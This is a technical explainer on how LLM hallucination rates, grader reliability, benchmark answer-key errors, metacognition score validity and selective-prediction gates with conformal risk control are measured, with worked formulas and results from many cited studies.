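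Some of the difference comes from the conversation itself. In most subjects, hallucinations became more common with each turn, because the model builds on its own earlier text. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first answer turned up again later. The rate fell only in programming, perhaps because requests narrowed from building a whole program to repairing one function. A benchmark that uses a fresh session for each question can't detect either trend.

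A hallucination rate also depends on what kind of gap in a model's knowledge the test covers. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the HalluHard team asked about things that didn't exist and about obscure things that did, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented things but tended to make up answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few fragments in the training data are enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right. A test that asked only about invented things would therefore give a misleadingly low rate.

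The top-scoring model also varies by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience ranking, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall and in law, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health. A hospital choosing by the overall score would therefore have missed the model that scored best in health.

### Answers with sources

Many companies try to prevent hallucinations with retrieval. A search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and the model is supposed to base its answer on them. This changes what counts as a hallucination, because an answer can now be true but unsupported by the documents, or can cite a real document that doesn't support it.

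HalluHard counts both invented sources and unsupported content. On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of content that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the two rates were 6.4% and 51.6%. A reader who only checked that the sources existed would have missed most of the problems.

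Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested what retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems do when the documents don't contain the answer. They gave three commercial systems the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked every question three times. While checking the collection, they found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer, and kept those questions to test whether the systems would decline to answer.

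The hallucination rates in this table come from applying the AA-Omniscience formula to their results:

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 37% | over 90% | about 17% |
| Answered when the documents lacked the answer | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |

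The three systems were almost equally reliable when they answered, but their hallucination rates ranged from 17% to over 90%. A system with a very high rate gave answers that were right 97% of the time. It failed so rarely that nearly all its failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

In the last row, Gemini answered 53 of the 54 times when it should have declined, a risk that the share of wrong answers doesn't show. Although 33 of the 53 answers were factually right, do Rosario and colleagues count them all as violations, because the model must have relied on what it had learned in training. That would be fine for general-knowledge questions. But the model has no such knowledge of a company's own contracts, so the same habit would probably produce false answers about them. The researchers expect this but didn't test it on private documents.

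All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system had the lowest violation rate. It beat OpenAI's system by one question out of 18, which could easily be chance, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is much too large to be chance. The OpenAI and Gemini systems had instructions to decline when the documents didn't help and CustomGPT.ai's didn't, so that difference didn't favour CustomGPT.ai. The systems ran older or cheaper models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with little or no written reasoning.

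Citations also didn't show that an answer was correct. On questions that the documents could answer, CustomGPT.ai's system gave 64 wrong answers, and 98% of them cited sources. In most cases, the search had found material that didn't settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

### Work done by agents

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can look up facts it doesn't recall. A high hallucination rate on closed-book questions may matter less if the agent searches when it needs to. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that recall few facts but often decline to answer could suit such work, because they can pass a question to a search tool instead of guessing. The agent can still make other mistakes, such as misreading a document or relying in step 30 on a figure it made up in step 3.

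Finding those mistakes requires checking the finished work. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, another benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, gives agents 120 private legal tasks from 24 practice areas. Three model judges grade each document an agent produces against a list of requirements and compare it with the case files. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets every requirement. An earlier version checked only the requirements, so a memo could have passed with an invented fact.

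## How are the scores checked against ground truth?

Calibration error, pass^k and the hallucination rate are all calculated from answers that a grader has marked right or wrong, so any mistakes in the grading or the answer key carry over into the scores. Even if every answer is marked correctly, a score may not measure the quality it is named after.

### Where the right answers come from

Many benchmarks use *reference answers*, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in AA-Omniscience. A short reference answer can't cover a long medical or legal text, so evaluators may ask *experts* to label its errors. Other benchmarks, such as HalluHard, compare the answer with *source documents*. *Executable checks* need no reader because a computer runs the model's code against tests or compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one it should have produced.

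Even executable checks, which seem the most objective, can be wrong, because people write the programs. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations, a program generates the reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that this program didn't apply an instruction in the question that a certain line of the calculation can't fall below zero. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so the benchmark had been penalising models for following the instructions on 9% of its questions. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also reappear in later benchmarks that reused its questions, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

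Some questions, such as whether to change careers, have no ground truth. A grader can still check the facts in the reply for hallucinations, and software can check whether the model gives the same advice twice. But nobody can calculate how well calibrated the advice is, because that requires a correct answer to compare it with.

Evaluators often use opinion instead of ground truth. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and human experts which of two AI-written research reports was better. Over ten pairs of reports, the model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The model therefore predicted an expert's opinion at least as well as another expert did. But random choices would agree 50% of the time, so there was little shared opinion to measure. MEDLEY-BENCH also relies on opinion in its ambiguous cases,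 where it uses a consensus.

### What an imperfect grader does to a score

Suppose h is the true hallucination rate, s is the share of hallucinations that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and c is the share of sound answers that it clears (its specificity). The grader will then report a rate of

reported rate = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

If 2% of answers are hallucinations and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the reported hallucination rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0474, or about 4.7%. In 1,000 answers, the grader catches 18 of the 20 hallucinations but also flags about 29 of the 980 sound answers. The reported rate is more than twice the true one, and about 60% of the flagged answers are sound.

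This grader's two kinds of error cancel out when the true hallucination rate is (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 23% here. The grader overstates the rate for models below that level and understates it for models above it, so models look more alike than they are. A model that never hallucinated would still get a reported rate of 3%. Halving the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the reported rate only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

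If s and c are known, solving the formula for h gives the true rate:

h = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here that is (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87 = 0.02. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models. They estimate s and c by having people label a sample of answers that the grading model has also graded.

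When the hallucination rate is low, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If the true rate is 2% and the evaluator believes the specificity is 97% when it is really 96%, the grader will report 5.7% and the corrected rate will be 3.1%. Estimating specificity precisely enough takes a lot of human labelling. With the method of Lee and colleagues, a corrected rate of 2% based on 1,400 labelled answers would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, even if the grader assessed an unlimited number of further answers. Counting the hallucinations in those 1,400 answers would give a margin of about 0.7 points. For a low rate and a grader of this quality, the evaluator would therefore get a more precise estimate by using the human labels alone.

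Model graders help more when the true rate is near 50% and the grader is very accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to do better than using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines two other weaknesses of the correction. First, it becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. This quantity is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Second, s + c − 1 can differ greatly between the models being graded. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when grading those from Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who measures s and c on one model's answers and reuses them for another can therefore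 rank the two models in the wrong order. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected scores favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

No correction can help if the score leaves out what the grader found. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, but the automated gate reported no failures. With a reported rate of 0 and no false alarms, the formula gives a true rate of 0 for any sensitivity above zero. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about orders and carts under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores and failed a conversation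 only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule.

### How often do graders agree with experts?

A high rate of agreement can be meaningless when errors are rare. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared a model grader with clinicians on AI-written reports about hospital cases. They agreed about hallucination in all 30 comparisons because neither found any. A grader that never reported a hallucination would have agreed just as often, so the result is no evidence that this one can detect hallucinations.

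*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) has the best recent measurement of detection. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked errors in a first pass, and GPT-5 searched for errors separately. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers resolved any disagreements.

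The first-pass readers each caught only about 20% of the errors that the experts or fact-checkers confirmed. GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed, and about 90% of its flags were correct. These figures overstate GPT-5's performance, because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments before giving a final verdict. The figures also exclude errors that nobody flagged.

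A good detector can look useless if the labels are incomplete. The first-pass readers unanimously marked an error in only six sections. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the sections on which these readers agreed, 98% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as false alarms. The measured hallucination rate would also have been far too low. If the true rate is 10%, a reader who catches one error in five and raises no false alarms will report a rate of 2%.

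Experts don't always agree on the ground truth. When two medical experts judged the same disputed section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Agreement is presumably higher on ordinary sections, since the researchers chose these sections because they were disputed. Still, a claim that at most 1% of answers contain an error means little if experts disagree about what counts as an error in more than 1% of them.

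Model graders can disagree even more. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five of them looked for hallucinations in answers from two versions of an AI dental hygiene coach. For one version, Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5% of the answers and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 21.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught hallucinations that the others missed, or it may have been too strict, and it would take expert labels to find out which. If a gate required a hallucination rate below 5%, this version would pass with Granite-4.2-30B as the grader and fail with GPT-6.1 Sol.

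A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests, because models make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Among the most accurate graders the dependence was stronger, even between models from different companies.

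### When the answer key is wrong

As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. Of 308 cases recorded as errors, they attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The automatic grader gave no credit, although this equals the answer key's √6P/18.

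After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. The two figures come from different sets of questions, because the physicists removed 86 of the 202 as flawed. In this and three other benchmarks, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A wrong answer key makes a capable model fail every time, so this selection favours finding wrong keys. It also misses cases where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong key.

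Errors in the answer key distort metacognition scores as well as accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, but the key is wrong on a tenth of the questions. The grader will mark only 81% of its answers right, so a calibrated model will appear overconfident by nine points. Scale AI's published calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, so they may partly reflect such errors in the key. In self-consistency tests, a model that keeps giving the right answer when the key is wrong will look the same as one that keeps repeating a misconception.

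Models can help find errors in an answer key, but their majority vote can't settle which answers are wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated check of 1,000 such questions found the key wrong in 238 and right in 653, where the models had shared a mistake. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used models only to flag suspicious labels in a benchmark on the meanings of words in context, and left the decision to experts. It notes that when the leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels can determine their order.

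Corrected labels also depend on who corrects them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people review disputed hallucination labels for two sets of summaries, and the models' measured accuracy at detecting hallucinations rose. But the reviewers tended to call any sign of inconsistency a hallucination, and a stricter definition might have produced a smaller gain.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

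Correct marks show that a model got certain questions right. Construct validity concerns whether the resulting score measures metacognition, reliability or truthfulness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this question. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks that appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

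- 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 12% took their questions entirely from data that happened to be available, and another 27% did so partly.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.
- 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for models having seen the questions in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including several of the best-known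 hallucination rankings.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. The table lists what each would look like for the three kinds of score.

| Evidence | Metacognition | Self-consistency | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the test covers the whole quality | It includes confident errors, and decisions as well as stated confidence | It includes rewordings and shuffled options as well as exact repeats | It includes long answers and citations as well as short facts |
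| Agreement with other measures | Stated confidence and bets single out the same answers | Repeats and rewordings expose the same weak questions | Different benchmarks rank models similarly |
| Separation from general ability | Equally accurate models can get different scores | Models with equal accuracy on one try can differ over ten | Models that know equally many answers can differ |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | Discarding low-confidence answers reduces errors in use | Answers that repeat are more often right in use | Models with lower rates make fewer false statements in use |
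| Stability on retest | New questions of the same kind give a similar score | A new set of samples gives a similar score | New questions and another competent grader give a similar rate |

Few benchmarks have all five kinds of evidence. Two 2026 projects that tried to collect some of it for metacognition show how hard this is.

### Screening confidence for information

Some people answer a personality questionnaire by agreeing with everything or presenting themselves as flawless. Clinical questionnaires therefore include validity scales, which detect such patterns before anyone interprets the rest. *Before You Interpret the Profile* adapts these scales to the keep-or-withdraw and betting decisions of the 20 models in Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery.

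Cacioli computes six indices. They measure how often a model

- keeps a wrong answer,
- bets on a wrong answer,
- withdraws an answer to a question on which at least 85% of the models keep theirs,
- withdraws a right answer,
- withdraws right answers more than wrong ones (the difference between the two rates), and
- gives its more common response, whether that is keep or withdraw.

A model's confidence reports count as invalid if, for example, the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws at least half of its right ones. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 3 1B had invalid reports. For the other 16 models, keeping an answer correlated only weakly with the answer being right, with an average correlation of 0.18.

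The screen catches extreme patterns but can miss milder ones. Cacioli tested it on simulated models, and one that kept a random 80% of its answers passed, even though its decisions contained no information about correctness. Invalid reports can still be very informative. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 25% of the answers it kept and 99% of those it withdrew. Its confidence had an ROC area of 0.03, so reversing its decisions would give 0.97. It also bet on many of the answers it withdrew, so the problem may be how it handled the keep-or-withdraw question.

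A companion paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), tests whether the screen predicts which models become more accurate under selective prediction, which keeps only the answers a model is most confident in. The 14 models that the screen classed as valid had an average ROC area of 0.62, compared with 0.36 for the three it classed as invalid. Keeping the most confident 70% of answers raised the valid models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average and lowered the invalid models' by 0.8.

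Much of the difference in ROC area came from DeepSeek-R1. Without it, the invalid models averaged 0.52. One of the valid models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 0.54. The companion paper also moved Gemma 3 1B from invalid to a new "indeterminate" class, which widened the gap between valid and invalid models.

More importantly, the screen and the outcome use the same answers and measure nearly the same thing, as Cacioli acknowledges. When the screen used a random half of the questions and the outcome used the other half, the gap shrank but never reversed. This is some evidence that the result is stable within this battery, but not that it holds for other benchmarks or real use. Cacioli also did not repeat the battery to see whether the models would get the same classifications.

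Like the withdraw delta, the screen is less reliable for accurate models, because they make few errors. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which applies the screen to small models, reports the result as "insufficient" when any type of answer, such as wrong answers that the model withdrew, occurs fewer than five times. Two of the three invalid models in the companion paper do not meet that minimum. Cacioli estimates that a model with more than 95% accuracy may need at least 1,000 questions.

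### A prediction about people that failed

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested eight models and 69 people on five tasks. Two tasks asked for confidence in factual answers, and the other three covered errors in arguments, the limits of one's knowledge and flaws in a chain of reasoning. Before collecting the human data, Oliveira predicted that people with more education would score higher, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30. This result would have been outside evidence that the test measures a general ability that develops in people. The correlation was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.10.

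Oliveira accepted this result and dropped the claim that the test measures a human ability. But 97% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and with so little variation in education, even a real relationship would have been hard to see.

The other evidence is also weak. Scores on the two factual tasks should broadly agree, since both test how well confidence matches correctness. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best of the eight models on one and worst on the other. In the second task, it stated 100% confidence on 11 of 12 questions and 95% on the remaining one. The grader marked four of its answers wrong, but two were right. One named the 1998 Nobel laureates in physics with a middle initial that the answer key left out, and the other gave "Lord Ismay" where the key had "Hastings Ismay". These grading errors made Flash look less accurate than it was, but they did not affect its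 nearly constant confidence.

Scores on the task about the limits of knowledge initially had a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on ARC-Challenge, a test of science knowledge, so the task barely separated metacognition from general ability. After Oliveira replaced the questions, the correlation fell to 0.54. Neither figure is precise, because the correlations cover only eight models and some of the ARC-Challenge scores were estimates.

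When retested, some models produced identical output, and the others' results had a correlation of 0.93 with their earlier ones. But the retest used the same questions, so it shows that the procedure is repeatable, not that new questions would give similar scores. None of the five tasks fully met Oliveira's standard for agreement among the human participants. Agreement was based on whether people answered each question correctly, so low agreement could simply mean that different people made different mistakes.

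### Useful without deserving its name

A score can predict errors without measuring the quality it is named after. Cacioli argues this in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, describing the screen as a test for "informative confidence" rather than genuine metacognition. Someone who only wants to know which answers to check first doesn't need to know whether a model introspects or has merely learned which questions tend to be hard.

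It is enough for a confidence score to predict errors, whatever the reason, if the evaluator has measured how well it does so on recent cases from the same use, with the same model and the same way of asking for confidence. Suppose a hospital finds that its model's low-confidence answers are wrong ten times as often as its high-confidence ones, because the model is less confident about long questions, which happen to be harder. The hospital can use the score to decide which answers a pharmacist should check. But if staff start writing shorter questions about equally difficult cases, the model will become more confident without becoming more accurate. The hospital would have to keep checking a sample of high-confidence answers to notice this change.

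A score's name matters when someone uses the score to predict untested behaviour. For example, a buyer might conclude from a high metacognition score on trivia that an agent will stop and ask for help when a task is beyond it. That inference requires the score to measure a general ability to recognise one's limits, and predicting errors on trivia isn't enough to show that it does.

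## Can a score decide which single outputs to release?

A hospital that can't check every answer from its model can use *selective prediction* to choose which ones to check. Software scores each answer, releases those above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

The gate's performance is measured by its coverage, here the share of answers it releases, and by the error rate among those answers, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too. Model B, the invented model that stated 95% confidence on 700 answers and 45% on 300, allows only one useful gate. Releasing the 700 gives a coverage of 70% and an error rate of 5%, and leaves a person with 300 answers to check, 165 of them wrong. A score with more distinct values allows more combinations of coverage and error rate.

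*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than language models, to Chow, who derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the relevant probabilities are known. Nobody knows these probabilities for a language model, so developers have to choose the threshold using answers they have already graded.

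### Eight scores for the same model

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares eight confidence scores by how many answers each could release at a given accuracy. The answers came from one small open model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the model reads a passage and copies out the words that answer the question. The rest were multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A program graded the answers against references and marked 81% of the 10,705 test answers right.

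Their own score comes from a tiny classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of the answer. The classifier has 2,305 adjustable numbers, and they trained it on about 75,000 other graded answers. For models whose internal state is not accessible, they trained three predictors that use only the text of the passage, question and answer.

The other four scores needed no training on these questions. They were the average probability of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model stated with its answer, the confidence it gave when grading the answer in a separate call, and the output of Laya, a small model built to make decisions rather than write text. The table leaves out two of the text-only predictors, which had the same ROC area as the one shown.

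| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | ROC area | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only predictor (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
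| Model grading its own answer | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stated confidence was useless for deciding which answers to release here, because no threshold on it gave a set that was even 90% right. A buyer who looked only at calibration error would still choose it over the classifier. Stated confidence took only 8 distinct values across more than 10,000 answers, and most of them were near the model's overall accuracy. It was therefore well calibrated but uninformative, like model A, which always gave 80%. A score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would have had a resolution of about 0.154 (0.81 × 0.19). The classifier achieved about 40% of that and stated confidence about 8%.

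The classifier's poor calibration is easy to repair. The classifier was underconfident, partly because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into observed accuracy without changing their order, and the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006. Platt scaling also reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.009, but the ROC area for stated confidence stayed at 0.57 because rescaling can't move a right answer ahead of a wrong one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, and models A and C illustrate this.

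The ROC area can mislead a buyer too. Token probabilities and all three text-only predictors had an area of 0.80, yet their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9% to 23%. The area averages over every threshold, but a strict accuracy target depends only on the highest-scoring answers, so a few errors among them can make the gate nearly useless.

At the 95% target, the classifier's gate released wrong answers to about 3% of all questions (5% of 62.1%). The remaining errors went to the reviewers, and 43% of the answers they received were wrong, compared with 19% overall. The error rate would fall from 19% to 3% if reviewers caught every error, which is optimistic given how many errors the first-pass readers missed in Cecil and Freedman's study.

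These coverage figures come from thresholds that Alves and Vermeersch chose and tested on the same answers, which can make a score look better than it is. They repeated the test with thresholds chosen on nine tenths of the answers and applied to the remaining tenth. The classifier's results barely changed, but one text-only predictor whose threshold was set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2%, so its released answers were wrong nearly twice as often as intended.

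### New questions, same threshold

The classifier did worse on question sets it hadn't seen in training. Alves and Vermeersch tested it on six, including biomedical questions, film plots, school textbooks and reading exams. The model itself got only 65% of these questions right. The classifier still ranked the answers fairly well, with an average ROC area of 0.82. But at the same threshold of 0.5, the share of released answers that were right fell from 95% on the original test to 88% on the new sets, so the error rate more than doubled.

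The gate also failed in different ways on different sets. On DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage, a quarter of the answers it released were wrong. On the textbook questions, 11% of released answers were wrong, but the gate withheld 79% of the right ones.

Choosing a new threshold for the new questions restored 95% accuracy, at a coverage of 20.7% instead of 62.1%. No other score gave more than 0.4% coverage at that accuracy. Choosing a threshold this way requires graded answers from the new setting. Alves and Vermeersch chose and tested these thresholds on the same answers, so 20.7% is a best case.

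Most of the evidence concerns finding an answer in a passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, the classifier's ROC area was only 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.70. The sample is small, but this result gives little reason to expect the classifier to catch a model's confident errors. The study used a single small model, and a larger one might state or judge its confidence much better. It also left out methods that compare repeated answers. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

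*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a prompt-only gate on eleven models, including GPT-5.5. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average rating is at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the models answered 87.6% on average. Accuracy among those answers was 89.7%, compared with 86.9% when the models reasoned step by step and had to answer every question.

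The gate was only slightly better than discarding answers at random. About 69% of the abstentions were on questions the models would have got right. Şenol also reports that wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, though they made up about 10.3% of the answers given. A guarantee can apply to the error rate among all questions or among answers given, and the difference between the two grows as a gate releases fewer answers.

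### A limit on wrong releases

A threshold that worked on past answers may have worked partly by luck. *Conformal risk control* chooses a threshold so that a limit on errors also holds for future cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works for any loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. One such loss is 1 when a gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, because raising the threshold can withhold a wrong answer but never release a new one.

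The developer collects n labelled cases, each consisting of a question, the model's answer, its score and a grade. The general rule then requires

(n/(n + 1)) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ target

where B is the largest possible loss. With a loss of 0 or 1, this becomes

(wrong releases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition. With 500 labelled cases and a target of 5%, the number of wrong releases plus 1 can be at most 501 × 0.05 = 25.05, so the gate may release at most 24 wrong answers.

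The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the new case, which is that the gate releases a wrong answer. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 501 cases in the combined set. At most 25 of those can be wrong releases, so the chance that the new case is one of them is at most 25/501, just under 5%. The argument works for any model and any score, however bad.

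But the 5% is a share of all questions, including those that the gate sends to a person. The error rate among the released answers can be higher:

error rate among released answers ≤ target/coverage

If the gate releases 60% of the answers, up to 8.3% (5/60) of the released answers may be wrong, and if it releases only 20%, up to 25% (5/20) may be.

Even a worthless score can meet the target. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its scores are random numbers. A gate that releases a random quarter of the answers will release a wrong one on 5% of questions, as the rule requires, but 20% of the released answers will be wrong. This guarantee may satisfy a hospital manager who wants to limit the total number of errors that reach the wards, but a pharmacist who has just received a released answer needs a limit on the share of released answers that are wrong.

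### A limit on errors among released answers

The conformal rule can't simply use the error rate among released answers as its loss, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose a gate releases ten answers, two of them wrong. If a stricter threshold removes four of the right ones, the error rate rises from 20% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise as well as fall as the threshold gets stricter.

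Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle this case by testing thresholds one at a time. The developer fixes a list of thresholds before looking at the labelled cases, and also chooses an acceptable risk of getting the threshold wrong, called δ. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the answers it releases, m, and the wrong ones among them, k.
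2. Calculate how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were exactly the target. This is P(Binomial(m, target) ≤ k).
3. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The resulting threshold keeps the error rate among released answers at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure, because a developer who tested a hundred thresholds and kept any that passed would have a hundred chances to accept a bad one by luck.

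Suppose a threshold releases 300 of the same 500 labelled answers, and the target and δ are both 5%. At a true error rate of 5%, the expected number of errors among the 300 is 15. The chance of 8 or fewer is 3.4%, and the chance of 9 or fewer is 6.5%, so the threshold passes only if at most 8 of the released answers are wrong. The developer therefore has to observe an error rate of 2.7% or less to show that the true rate is at most 5%. Conformal risk control would have allowed 24 errors. A threshold that releases fewer than 59 of the labelled answers can't pass even with no errors.

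Newer methods are designed to release more answers in exchange for a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds on average over possible labelled samples, with a correction for how much the threshold shifts when one case is removed. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 labelled images, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and learn-then-test was much more conservative. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives related guarantees for language models. The method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) is simpler, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many labelled cases.

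### How many answers get through?

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied a similar test to seven open models. Their score was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, chose the threshold on one half and measured its error rate on the other. The table shows five of the models' results on TriviaQA. Coverage is averaged over the splits in which at least one threshold passed.

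| Model | Error rate with no gate | Coverage, 5% target | Splits with no passing threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 0 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |

Qwen2.5 14B made the fewest errors without a gate, but at the 5% target it released fewer answers than Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy evidently separated right answers from wrong ones better for Llama than for Qwen. A buyer who needs a strict gate therefore can't pick the model by accuracy alone.

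Some models couldn't meet the 5% target. For Vicuna 7B, an older model, no threshold passed in 99 of the 100 splits. Dong and Shinnou point out that this is the correct outcome when the score isn't good enough, since the alternative is to release answers without support for the claim that they meet the target.

On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B had no passing threshold in 86 of 100 splits, and in the other 14 the average error rate on new questions was 5.5%, above the target. This type of guarantee limits how often a bad threshold passes, and it counts finding no threshold as a success. It doesn't limit the share of bad thresholds among those that pass, so if a model rarely passes, a pass is more likely to be luck.

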